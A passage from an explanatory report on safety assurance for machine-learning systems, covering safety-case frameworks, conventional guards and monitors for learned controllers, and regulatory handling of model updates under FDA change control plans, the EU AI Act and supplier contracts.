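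All of this resembles AMLAS, but the resemblance is not independent support for either, because Paterson and colleagues report that AMLAS informed the draft of ISO/PAS 8800.

Like the Landscape, the specification leaves its users to work out the hardest numbers. Zeller and Schnitzer point out that it does not specify which AI safety requirements a system must fulfil. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the specification assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for Level 3 driving, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked.

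Newer kinds of model create further gaps. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) examines large language models in vehicles, using delayed steering as an example hazard, and finds that ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 offer incomplete solutions. AMLAS would not fill these gaps, because Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for conventional models such as image classifiers.

### Harms outside the hazard log

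Because a vehicle can meet its collision target and still treat people badly, Habli and colleagues put an ethical argument above the system and model arguments. They call the result the BIG (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) argument. The ethical argument contains claims about benefit, harm, human autonomy and justice, supported by transparency. It also makes trade-offs explicit, such as between privacy and safety.

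The claim about justice is the biggest addition to an ordinary safety case. The team has to show that the system shares benefits and risks fairly, exposes no group to risk without benefit, and does not entrench existing inequalities. At the factory, the owner saves money on transport while the people in the aisles face the risk of a collision. The owner might argue that the vehicles spare those people from pushing heavy pallets, but a contract cleaner who never moved pallets gains nothing from that.

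In another example, a robot helps people with long-term conditions get dressed at home. It has to monitor them while they are partly undressed, and it can connect them to a remote support team. An analysis limited to collisions and pinched fingers would leave out privacy and dignity, which may matter just as much to the person. Habli and colleagues admit that there are few practical methods for turning such principles into specific requirements, so this part of the argument is harder to test than a claim about stopping distance.

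### Component scores and system safety

Critics of dedicated arguments can point out that a good score for a component does not make the system safe. Schnitzer and colleagues concede this and warn that fixed thresholds for every metric could lead to wrong conclusions and false confidence, because it may be unclear how a component's score affects the whole system.

The track detector is a good example. Distant track covers very few pixels in the image, so a detector that missed it completely might score almost as well as one that was slightly inaccurate along the edges of the rails. But a train takes a long distance to stop, so detecting obstacles matters most on the distant track.

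Schnitzer and colleagues want safety, AI and domain experts to judge the component evidence together and record in the safety case why it is adequate. This would probably help here, because a railway engineer would ask about the distant track and the team could then score it separately. But the experts cannot turn a pixel score into a number of collisions per year by joint judgement, and two teams might choose different thresholds.

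The stop-sign example comes closer to solving the problem because its team calculates the thresholds from braking distances and the number of signs on the road, and other projects should do the same where they can. Paterson and colleagues still list open questions, including how to define precise metrics and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

### Concerns that nobody listed

Synoptix objects that a team cannot tell whether a catalogue of risks is complete, and the same objection applies to lists of AI safety concerns. Schnitzer and colleagues say that their method does not estimate a system's probability of causing harm and should be only one part of a safety case. Zeller and Schnitzer add that published lists of concerns are not presented as complete. They make a similar complaint about AMLAS, because the pedestrian braking study had a huge argument for a very restricted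 operating domain, and they thought it unclear whether that argument was complete.

Zeller and Schnitzer defend the lists by comparing them to established methods of hazard identification. A HAZOP team can also overlook a hazard, but that isn't a reason for chemical plants to stop doing HAZOPs. The comparison is fair, although engineers have had much longer to learn how pipes and valves fail. The Landscape also includes a search for unknown weaknesses (VR3.3), which at least makes someone responsible for looking beyond the list.

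A list is also useful when the team cannot complete it. Whoever approves the train can see that the evidence on corner cases is missing, which an overall accuracy figure would not show, and can refuse permission or limit where the train runs.

### The cost for a small firm

The train study needed ten rows for three concerns. At that rate, 20 concerns would need about 67 rows for one component. Each row would need its own evidence, and a panel of experts would have to agree on thresholds for many of them. A factory with 40 vehicles may not employ a data scientist, and larger firms could struggle with the work too. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) criticises one published set of safety argument templates because engineers have to fill them in and validate them by hand, which may not scale well to large systems with several learned components.

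Reusable templates could save some of this work. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and used them to build a library of templates that set out how claims, arguments and evidence fit together. The library also has smaller patterns for recurring problems, such as judging a system when there is no agreed right answer to compare it with. They tried the approach on a government system for evaluating tenders, which is weak evidence that it would work for a machine that can injure people.

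Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing a safety argument can be dangerous if people apply it where it does not fit. For example, a template for a dry indoor hall would include no claim about rain, and a factory that used it for vehicles in its loading yard might not notice the omission.

The factory would probably save more by dividing the work with its supplier. The supplier has the training data and the development log, so it could write most of the argument about data, training and verification once and share it with all its customers. The factory would describe its own hall and hazards, set the safety requirements and test the model on its own vehicles. If its requirements were stricter or its hall darker than the supplier had assumed, the supplier would have to add evidence.

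This arrangement works only if the contract gives the factory the right to see the supplier's evidence and to hear about updates before they arrive. Some suppliers will refuse, perhaps because the data are valuable or because they bought the model from someone else. The factory would then have no evidence for the middle stages of AMLAS, however carefully it tested the vehicle. It could justify relying on the model only as far as its own test results supported.

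## The view that safety should rest on conventional protection

A factory whose supplier keeps its training data secret cannot write most of a safety argument for the navigation model. Some engineers would not rely on such an argument even if the supplier shared everything. They would assume that the model could give a dangerous command at any moment, and would base the safety case on a guard, such as the vehicle's safety scanner, that they can assure by established methods. When the supplier ships a new model, the main argument still holds if the guard and its assumptions are unaffected. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, call this aim "safe use of AI", as opposed to "safe AI".

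### Why testing gives too little confidence

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have spent decades on the assurance of critical systems such as aircraft controls. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they argue that these systems need orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday ones. A safety case has to establish how often the system fails dangerously and how sure the assessors are of that figure. For a critical system, that might mean 95% confidence that it fails dangerously less than once in a billion hours.

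To show with 95% confidence that a product fails less than once in 1,000 hours, testers need about 3,000 hours without a failure, which is four months on one machine. To show that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they need about three billion hours, which would take a thousand machines running day and night about 340 years. The factory vehicle's target of one collision in 100,000 years is close to the second rate, at about 1.1 collisions per billion hours.

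Engineers of conventional software supplement testing by understanding how the software works in every circumstance. Bloomfield and Rushby say this is seldom feasible for learned behaviour. That leaves random testing, robustness checks and red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and these give very low confidence. They think more of these tests will not help, because critical systems need different methods of development and justification.

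A guard avoids the problem because its failure rate doesn't have to be nearly as low. It has to work only when the model has already made a dangerous error, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands may be enough, and about 3,000 successful trials would show that. A guard can also be simple. Bloomfield and Rushby compare it to checking an animal's health by its temperature, breathing and heart rate. Nuclear plants similarly monitor the state of a reactor core with a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity.

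### How a guarded system works

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy, at the University of York, published a white paper on AI guardrails around January 2025, and called them a growing trend in discussions of the risks of AI models. To see how a guard works, imagine a drone with two limits, a stall margin and an exclusion zone. A stall margin keeps the drone fast enough for its wings to hold it up, and an exclusion zone is an area it must not enter. In a drone like this, the guard might work as follows:

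1. **Output.** The AI controller issues a command, such as a turn towards a building it has to photograph.
2. **Independent check.** The guard reads its own airspeed sensor and satellite position, and calculates whether the command would break either limit.
3. **Fallback.** If it would, the guard blocks the command and hands control to a simple autopilot, which holds a safe speed and turns away.
4. **Recovery.** Once the drone is well inside its limits, the guard gives control back to the AI. After several interventions in one flight, the autopilot lands the drone instead.

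The guard must act early enough for the fallback to work. At 20 metres per second and a 30-degree bank, a drone flying straight at a boundary needs about 71 metres to turn away, plus 20 metres if the guard takes a second to react. Triggering the guard 100 metres from the boundary would then leave only about 9 metres to allow for wind. The two limits also interact. An aircraft stalls at a higher speed when it banks, so a slow drone near a boundary cannot turn as hard.

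The guard checks only that the result is safe, not whether the AI made a good decision. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the Office for Nuclear Regulation, points out that if a conventional system could always work out the right output, engineers would use it instead of the AI. Adelard therefore distinguishes a safe region, where the system can do no harm, from an effective region, where tests show that the AI does its job. Normal operation should stay inside both. The effective region is harder to define because a learned model can fail on unusual cases well inside it.

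Engineers can sometimes do without the check. If a valve physically cannot open far enough to cause harm, the system is safe whatever the AI commands, and no model update can change that. But Adelard notes that the system would be just as safe if a random number generator controlled the valve. The operator still has to show that using AI is better than using a conventional controller.

### Which guards survive a model update

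Adelard describes three types of monitor, and a model update affects them differently:

| Monitor | What it watches | What engineers must do after a model update |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Surroundings and inputs, such as the light level | Check that the new model copes with the same range of conditions |
| Health | The model's internal state or its confidence in an answer | Validate the monitor again, and often reset its threshold |
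| Behaviour | Commands and movements, such as speed and position | Confirm that its assumptions still hold |

Health monitors are the weakest support for this view because they are usually part of the model or depend on its outputs. Adelard says that a model's confidence value is at best an approximation, and warns against treating it as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes one method in which developers train the model to report its own confidence. They must then find a safe threshold by testing, and repeat this after every change to the model.

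Another method makes small changes to the input and checks whether the model's answer changes. It needs no access to the model's internals, so it suits models that suppliers update often. It can still miss an unfamiliar object, because the model may give the same wrong answer every time.

Even environment monitors have limits. A photocell can detect that a hall is too dark, but no simple sensor can detect that a scene is unlike the training data, and Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors for that purpose. The case for conventional protection is strongest for devices that monitor behaviour, such as the drone's guard and the factory's scanner.

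### A railway experiment with two guards

In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) tested two safeguards on a simulated self-driving train in a shunting yard. The train used a learned image model to detect stop and proceed signals.

The first guard, a safety shield, was part of a formal model, a mathematical description of the track, signals and train that software can check for errors. The shield used the known signal locations to ignore any signal that the image model reported in the wrong place, and to stop the train if the image model detected nothing where a signal should be. The second guard, a certificate checker, used conventional image processing to look for expected features, such as outlines, in the part of the picture where the image model reported a signal. If it could not confirm the signal, it rejected the detection.

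The researchers ran 500 simulations of each arrangement. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further.

| Safety shield | Certificate checker | Distance travelled (model units) | Runs with no dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 6.4 | 100% |
| No | Yes, except for stop signals | 6.1 | 100% |
| No | Yes | 221.2 | 63.2% |
| Yes | No | 247.8 | 82.8% |
| Yes | Yes, except for stop signals | 247.0 | 80.4% |
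| Yes | Yes | 216.8 | 63.0% |

Without a guard, the train was completely safe, but only because it hardly moved. Its image model kept detecting stop signals that did not exist, and the train halted at the first one. Adding either guard allowed the train to move, but about one run in six became dangerous even in the best of the useful arrangements.

Adding the full checker to the shield made the train less safe. Gruteser and colleagues traced this to real signals that the checker wrongly rejected. If the train had already seen a signal to proceed and the signal then changed to stop, the shield no longer applied, and the train could run past it. Exempting stop signals from the checker brought the share of safe runs back to 80.4%, which fits this explanation. With 500 runs, the remaining gap to 82.8% could easily be chance.

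These percentages are weak evidence about real trains, because the simulation used still images taken from videos to match the train's position, and the custom image model made many mistakes. The design flaw is more informative. The checker examined only the image model's output, so it could reject a false detection but could not find a signal the model had missed. A scanner with its own view of the aisle does not have this weakness.

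### What to check when the model changes

The safety case for a guarded vehicle needs four main claims: the guard detects danger in time, the fallback works, the model and guard do not fail together, and the model does not trigger the guard too often. The test reports supporting the first two normally remain valid after a model update. Someone has to recheck the other two claims, along with the assumptions behind all four.

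The guard can lose its independence even if no one changes it. For example, the new navigation model might perform better because it also takes readings from the safety scanner, but then one dirty lens could cause both the model and the guard to fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends analysing shared inputs like this. It also recommends keeping AI out of the guard so that engineers can verify how the guard behaves.

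The number of demands matters because the accident rate is that number multiplied by the chance that the guard fails on each demand. If the vehicle's only protection were a guard that fails once in 10,000 demands, and the old model made 100,000 dangerous errors over a million vehicle-years, the guard would miss 10 of them. That is one collision in 100,000 vehicle-years, which meets the target. If an update made the model err three times as often, the guard would miss 30 of 300,000 errors. The collision rate would triple to one in about 33,000 vehicle-years, even though every test report on the guard would still be correct.

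Across 40 vehicles, the demands would rise from about four a year to twelve, and it could take months to confirm the increase. The factory should compare the models before release, for example by running both on the same recorded journeys and counting the dangerous commands.

This calculation assumes that the new model makes the same kinds of error as the old one. Suppose that over the same million vehicle-years the old model also drove at five people who were leaning out of the racks, above the guard's beam. The guard missed all five, bringing the total to 15 collisions. A retrained model halves the errors involving people on the floor to 50,000, and the guard misses 5 of those. But the retrained model also drives at 15 people leaning out of the racks, and the guard misses them all. The total rises to 20 collisions, a third more than before, even though the model makes about half as many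 dangerous errors.

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in a simulated car. A neural network drove, and a separate monitor with its own lidar could apply the emergency brakes. The researchers saved the network at several stages of training and tested each version on the same journeys. They replayed each crash with the monitor's brakes enabled for the last two seconds, to see how many the monitor prevented. They found that improving the network could make the monitor less effective, and that extra training could make the network safer but the car less safe.

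The driver was primitive and at an early stage of training, so the study shows that the effect is possible, not that it is common. It still weakens the claim that evidence about a guard remains valid after an update. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that every change to the network invalidates the estimate of how many dangerous situations the monitor catches and requires engineers to test the whole vehicle again. A factory could limit this retesting by showing that the guard handles every type of dangerous error equally well, but it would first have to raise the scanner's beam or add a second one.

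Finally, the engineer has to check the new model against each assumption behind the guard. If an update lets the drone fly at 30 metres per second instead of 20, the drone needs about 189 metres to react and turn away from a boundary. A guard that acts at 100 metres would work as specified, but the drone would still enter the exclusion zone.

Conventional engineering has the same weakness. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the fault in modern aircraft accidents has always been in the safety requirements or the analysis behind them, never in verifying that the system met those requirements. They cite the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving MCAS, an automatic flight control function whose designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. Engineers who rest the safety claim on a guard instead of a model therefore still need a good hazard analysis.

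### Hazards that only a learned guard can detect

The factory's scanner can be simple because it stops the vehicle for anything in its way and does not have to recognise people. A guard for the train would have to detect whether a signal is at stop, which a distance sensor cannot do. Adelard accepts that some AI behaviour may be too complex for a conventional monitor, so that only another AI system, perhaps a simpler one, could check it.

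Engineers who favour conventional protection would first try to make the AI's task easier. They could use a map in place of some recognition, as the railway's shield did for signal positions. They could also change the surroundings. Adelard suggests extra lighting for a system that needs good light, and a railway could fit signals that also transmit their state by radio.

If none of this works, a second learned model can act as the guard, but it is hard to say how much credit the safety case should give it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives the example of five sensors that are each right 90% of the time. If they fail independently, a majority vote is right 99.1% of the time. But if a type of object was missing from all their training data, all five may overlook it. Bloomfield and Rushby think that diverse components probably make a system much safer, but that the improvement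 is hard to measure. A learned guard may therefore prevent accidents without justifying a numerical claim in the safety case. Its owners would also need to justify its data, training and tests, which this approach was supposed to avoid.

### Guards that intervene too often

A guard set to act at the slightest sign of danger can make a system useless, and staff tired of restarting vehicles may look for ways to disable the guard. Tight limits also remove some of the reason for using AI. Adelard describes this as a trade-off, since a system with narrower limits is easier to monitor but does less.

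A guard can respond in stages. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, favour defence in depth, with a hierarchy of simpler systems guarding the AI. In the factory, one level of protection could slow the vehicle and another could stop it. With the braking figures used earlier for the scanner, a vehicle travelling at 1.2 metres per second needs 1.26 metres to stop. If the guard instead halves the speed when something appears 1.5 metres ahead, slowing down takes 1.04 metres and stopping from the lower speed takes another 0.41, for a total of 1.45 metres. The vehicle can still stop in time, and a worker who crosses the aisle and moves on causes only a brief delay. However, the staged guard leaves only five centimetres to spare, and it is more complicated, so there is more to verify.

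### Functions with no safe state

A factory vehicle can usually stop as its fallback. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests an "eyes closed" strategy for a road vehicle that has lost all its sensors, which is to slow down and stop. A fixed-wing drone that stops in mid-air will fall, so its fallback has to keep it flying and find somewhere to land. Its designers must therefore assure a working autopilot as well as a guard.

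Other functions are harder to protect. A guard cannot just switch off the model that recommends doses for sepsis patients, because a sudden change of dose is a hazard. It could hold the last dose and call a clinician, but that is safe only until the patient's condition changes. Adelard expects most handovers to go to a person, because a conventional system is unlikely to be able to do the AI's job. The hospital would have to show that a clinician can reach the bed and understand the situation before the held dose becomes dangerous.

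If no fallback stays safe for long enough, engineers who hold this view would keep the AI out of the function. Adelard likewise expects that AI will not be an option in certain highly critical applications. Supporters of a dedicated safety argument can object that this compares the AI with perfection instead of with the people or equipment now doing the job, even though they also cause deaths. The objection is strong where good evidence shows that the AI does better, but that evidence is hard to collect when the failures are very rare, as the billion-hour arithmetic shows.

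## The view that model changes should be agreed in advance

For software that reads lung scans, the closest thing to a physical guard is a doctor who looks at the same scan. The software's maker will want to retrain it as more scans arrive. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety generally needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that retrains every few months could still be waiting for a decision on one version when the next is ready.

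Some regulators and developers want to agree on model changes in advance. The developer lists the updates it expects to make, the tests for each, and the result that counts as a pass. If the approving authority agrees, the developer can release any listed update that passes, and every other change goes through the ordinary procedure.

The main attraction of agreeing changes in advance is speed. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the surgeons' society SAGES, warns that without such plans, regulation could delay improvements for patients. The factory has the same problem, since monthly updates would take 36 weeks a year. Suppose it spends eight weeks agreeing a plan for routine retraining, and the agreed tests take three working days per update. Twelve updates would take 36 working days, or about seven weeks, so the first year's total would be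 about 15 weeks.

Early agreement also makes it harder to relax the tests later. A developer who has spent two months on a new model wants to release it, and might persuade a change board that detecting 96% of crouching people is good enough. This would be more difficult if the board had set the pass mark at 97% before the work began.

If model changes follow a plan agreed in advance, the safety case has to justify the claim that any version that passes the agreed tests will be safe enough, including versions that nobody has built yet. Normally it has to justify that claim for only one version, which engineers have tested.

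### The three parts of an FDA plan

Congress added these plans, which FDA calls predetermined change control plans, to US device law in December 2022. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends the same three parts as the December 2024 edition, which explains each at length.

The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. FDA recommends a limited number, each specific enough to test. A manufacturer can plan to retrain on new data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or adapt the device for a subgroup of the patients it already covers, but it cannot plan to change what the device is for. The description should also state how often changes will be made, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version.

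The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. FDA wants the test data kept separate from the training data and generally collected at other sites. If a new version fails a test and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. The maker may repeat the test if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

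In the impact assessment, the maker compares the unchanged device to the device with each change made on its own, then considers how the changes affect one another and what they do together. The assessment covers the whole device, so a maker that retrains a ventilator's software should also consider the effect on the hardware.

The guidance is not binding, but it rests on binding law. If a maker departs from a device's authorised plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" in law, and FDA can seek to have it seized. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application. If FDA and the maker cannot agree on a plan, FDA may authorise the device without one.

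FDA also suggests a table that links each planned change to the parts of the protocol that apply to it. FDA has no authority over factory vehicles, but the factory's change board could use the same layout. The numbers here are illustrative:

| Planned change | Data | Retraining | Tests | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on new images from the east hall | Test images come from days that supplied no training images | Same model design; starts when 5,000 new images are ready | Detects at least 97% of crouching people; brakes hard for shadows no more often than the original | Two vehicles for a week, then all 40 |
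| Accept a second make of lidar | Same routes recorded with both makes | Readings from both makes | Same pass marks for each make, with some dummies in dark clothing | Only vehicles with the new unit |
| Move the model to a new onboard computer | No new data | None; engineers convert the existing model | All detection tests repeated on the new computer; response time no longer than before | One vehicle for a week, then the rest |

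The plan should also list changes it does not cover. The factory would exclude driving in the loading yard and anything that weakens the safety scanner's protection, such as a higher speed or a model that uses the scanner's readings.

### An update to a lung diagnosis device

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without an invasive procedure. The FDA authorised it together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how Fibresolve's developers later updated its diagnostic model under that plan.

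The plan had two main parts. The "pre-specifications" defined the types of change the developers could make, and the "algorithm change protocol" defined how they would develop and check each change. These correspond to the description of modifications and the modification protocol in FDA's guidance.

The developers retrained and tuned the model, then evaluated it on a locked test set. No patient's data appeared in more than one of the training, tuning and test sets. Otherwise, the model might do well on a test scan because it had learned that patient's lungs from another scan, and its score would be little evidence of how well it would do on new patients.

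The updated model then had to meet the same targets as the original device for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease that it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without the disease that it correctly rules out). The developers also had to check that its results in subgroups of patients were not worse than the previous version's by more than an agreed margin. An update that passed both tests could go into use without a new application to FDA.

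The fixed targets guard against a gradual fall in overall accuracy. Subgroups have less protection if the developers compare subgroup accuracy only with that of the previous version.

### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined 168 devices authorised in 2024 and found that only 28 (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were for radiology, four for neurology and three for anaesthesiology. American companies made 17, and the rest came from eight other countries. The count may include plans that companies never used.

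FDA recommends that the public summary of a device describe the planned changes, the test methods, the performance each change must reach and how users will hear about it. But many summaries leave out more basic information. Of the summaries for the 168 devices, 73 reported the sex of the patients in the data, and only 26 reported race or ethnicity. These totals include devices without a plan. A hospital that does not know how the original version performed for women cannot tell whether an update made it better or worse for them.

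*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance regimes, calls these plans the "standout innovation" in FDA's approach. It also reports that none of the more than 1,250 AI devices authorised so far used generative AI, so the experience with plans comes from narrower models. FDA's draft guidance *Predetermined Change Control Plans* proposes similar advice for non-AI devices.

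### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The United States leaves this question to each sector's regulator, as *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) points out. The European Union covers high-risk AI in many sectors with one law, the AI Act. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

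Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system then counts as new and needs another assessment. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning in use is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance, assessed it and documented it.

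CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a European regulation think tank, tests these definitions on a retailer that buys a system to rank job applicants:

| Change | Who makes it | Is it substantial? |
|---|---|---|
| Also assess existing staff for promotion, using attendance records and a new video feature | Retailer | Probably, unless the original assessment anticipated it |
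| Retrain on the last 12 months of applications | Retailer | Unclear; results may shift between groups of applicants |
| Adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist | Retailer | Unclear; the risk can change although the code has not |
| Replace the general-purpose model inside the system | Vendor | Depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it |

The retailer needs to be careful, because anyone who makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on a provider's duties. A human resources department that connected attendance records to a recruitment tool might not realise that it had made such a modification.

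CERRE cites the Blue Guide, the European Commission's handbook on product rules, under which a company doing a new assessment need not repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect. The same reasoning lets the factory keep its brake tests when it retrains the navigation model.

Providers have an incentive to write broad plans, because a change they anticipated is easier to make later. FDA can reject a vague plan before the device goes on sale. Under the AI Act, providers of recruitment systems normally do their own conformity assessment, so an outsider might not read the plan until something has gone wrong.

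The high-risk rules do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, amendments that took effect in July 2026 moved their start to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The Commission has published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk (summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox), but in June 2026 it was still preparing its guidance on substantial modification. CERRE would like that guidance to list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical device software already does.

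The EU Machinery Regulation will apply a similar definition to factory machines from January 2027. Under CERRE's rule of thumb for product law, a change is substantial if it goes beyond the original risk assessment, creates a hazard or raises the risk, and requires new protective measures. Retraining the vehicle to detect more crouching people would probably not count as substantial, but sending it into the loading yard probably would, because the factory would have to add protection against new hazards.

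### Changes made by suppliers

A plan commits only the company that wrote it. The factory bought its navigation model, so it may never see the supplier's plan, and it may not notice an update if the model runs on the supplier's servers.

The supplier can also change the vehicle's behaviour without changing the model. CERRE distinguishes changes to the model from changes to the surrounding system (such as its instructions and tools), safeguards (such as output filters) and human oversight. A contract that requires notice only of "model updates" would let a supplier relax a filter without telling anyone.

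Four contract terms would give the factory some control:

| Term | What the supplier agrees to | What the factory does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | Keep a named version running until the factory accepts a new one | Has each vehicle check the version at start-up and refuse to drive with an unknown one | The old version may stop receiving security fixes |
| Notice period | Announce each update and keep the old version available for a set time | Schedules its tests and a review | The time may be too short to deal with a failed test |
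| Release notes | List changes to the model, data, safeguards and known faults | Uses the list for its impact analysis | The supplier cannot report a side effect it has not found |
| Acceptance tests | Provide a copy for testing and let the factory refuse it | Tests the copy on its own routes before any vehicle uses it | The tests cover only conditions that someone has thought of |

The terms depend on each other. Pinning a model version is of little use if the supplier withdraws it a week after announcing a new one. If an update fails its three weeks of testing and review, the supplier might take four weeks to correct it, and a second three-week round would bring the total to ten weeks. A 30-day notice period would cover only the first attempt.

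Security fixes cannot always wait that long. The contract could allow the supplier to install an urgent fix immediately if the fix does not change the model's files or settings. The factory could then limit the vehicles' speed until it had finished its tests.

### Separate hazard logs for the manufacturer and the hospital

The National Health Service (NHS) in England already divides this work between suppliers and users. Its clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to companies that make health IT systems, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy them. Each side must keep a hazard log, write a clinical safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. Both must also apply their risk process to later modifications.

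The hospital needs its own log because it has information that the manufacturer does not. CERRE gives the example of a hospital with AI systems from several vendors. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards, and sets looser alarm limits for those the first system rated low-risk, so that false alarms don't overwhelm nurses.

Suppose the maker of the first system retrains it under an agreed plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Out of 1,000 patients, it now rates 150 as high-risk instead of 200. At least 50 patients will have looser alarm limits than before, although nobody has changed the ward system. The update may have passed every test in its plan, but the ward system now receives a mix of ratings that its own maker never tested.

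The first manufacturer could not record this hazard under DCB0129 unless it knew that the ward system used its ratings. The hospital could record it under DCB0160, and could run the ward system on past patients' data with the new ratings before accepting the update. Hospital staff would have reason to do this only if the manufacturer told them in the release note that the share of high-risk ratings had changed, not just that accuracy had improved.

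### Defence and national security

The AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so defence ministries need their own rules. Britain's policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers an AI system's whole life, so a project team remains responsible for the system after delivery, including when the supplier updates it.

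Suppliers may be reluctant to explain how their systems work, and security agencies may be unable to explain how they plan to use them. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a "system card" to deal with this. The card is a standard document that brings together legal, supply chain, performance, security and ethical information about a system. It becomes outdated when the system changes, so the contract should require a revised card with every update.

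### Facts that suppliers keep to themselves

A system card does not help if the supplier omits much of the information. Many new medical products rely on another company's foundation model, a large general-purpose model. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), device makers often know little about such a model's training data or design, which makes it hard to trace the cause of an error. This lack of information would make it just as hard to write an honest impact assessment for a change to the model.

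FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices, published on 18 August 2026, does not set policy. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA asked what it should expect of a device maker that does not control the underlying model. One possibility is to monitor the foundation model as well as the device built on it.

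Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that FDA also asked about "foundation model device master files". A supplier can use a master file to give FDA confidential information directly, and a device maker can refer to the file in its own application without reading it. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), filing one would not authorise the model for any use, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

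A master file would let the FDA check facts that a supplier will not share with its customers. The device maker still could not predict which of its tests an update might affect, and the hospital would know even less. A buyer without the supplier's facts has to repeat every test after each update. A large customer could insist on disclosure in the contract, but a factory with 40 vehicles may not have much influence over a large AI company.

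### Changes and effects that nobody foresaw

Critics point out that a plan written in January cannot include an idea the developers have in June. Supporters accept this and say the June idea should go through the ordinary procedure. The plan still saves reviewers time on routine retraining, which they can spend on the unusual change.

This answers the worry about unforeseen changes, but a planned change can also have unforeseen effects. Suppose the factory retrains its model on new images from the hall, as the plan allows. The new model detects 98% of crouching people, but the vehicle now drives closer to the racks. If no test in the plan measures that distance, the update will pass. An engineer reviewing the change in the ordinary way might have noticed this by watching the vehicle for an hour.

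The FDA's guidance reduces this risk. It recommends testing the functions a change might disturb as well as those it is meant to improve, and it calls for makers to monitor each device after an update. The factory's plan similarly puts an update on two vehicles for a week before the rest get it. This trial helps only if somebody watches those two vehicles for problems the plan doesn't mention.

A plan can also become outdated. If the factory agreed its pass marks when 20 people worked in the hall and there are now 60, the old marks may allow too many misses. In its advice, FDA addresses part of this problem by asking makers to explain how newer data will replace or supplement older data, so that the tests reflect current patients. The factory could also set an expiry date for the plan, after which the board would have to approve it again.

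### Permitted changes that add up

Small declines can add up even when each one passes, as the factory's half-point drops in detection did, and they are harder to spot when they affect only one group of patients. Suppose a plan lets sensitivity in any subgroup fall by up to three percentage points from the previous version, and one subgroup makes up a tenth of the patients with the disease. After four updates, sensitivity in that subgroup could be 12 points lower. That alone would lower overall sensitivity by only 1.2 points, and a gain of about 1.3 points among the other patients would cancel it out.

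FDA would have developers compare each new version with both the original device and the version just before it. If they do this for every subgroup, they will see the 12-point fall. They also need enough patients in each subgroup to tell a real decline from chance.

US law also prevents a series of planned updates from gradually lowering the standard for competitors. Many devices go on sale because their makers show that they are equivalent to an earlier device. If the earlier device has a plan for changes, makers must compare the new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. However, once FDA has cleared an updated version in a later application, other makers can use that version for comparison.

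Changes can also interact. If the maker plans ten changes and may carry out any combination of them, 1,023 altered versions are possible. Assessing every change alone, every pair, and all ten together would cover only 56 of these. This is a good reason to keep plans short. The problem is smaller than it looks, though, because the maker has to test each version it releases, and most of the 1,023 will never exist.

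### When an AI system chooses the update

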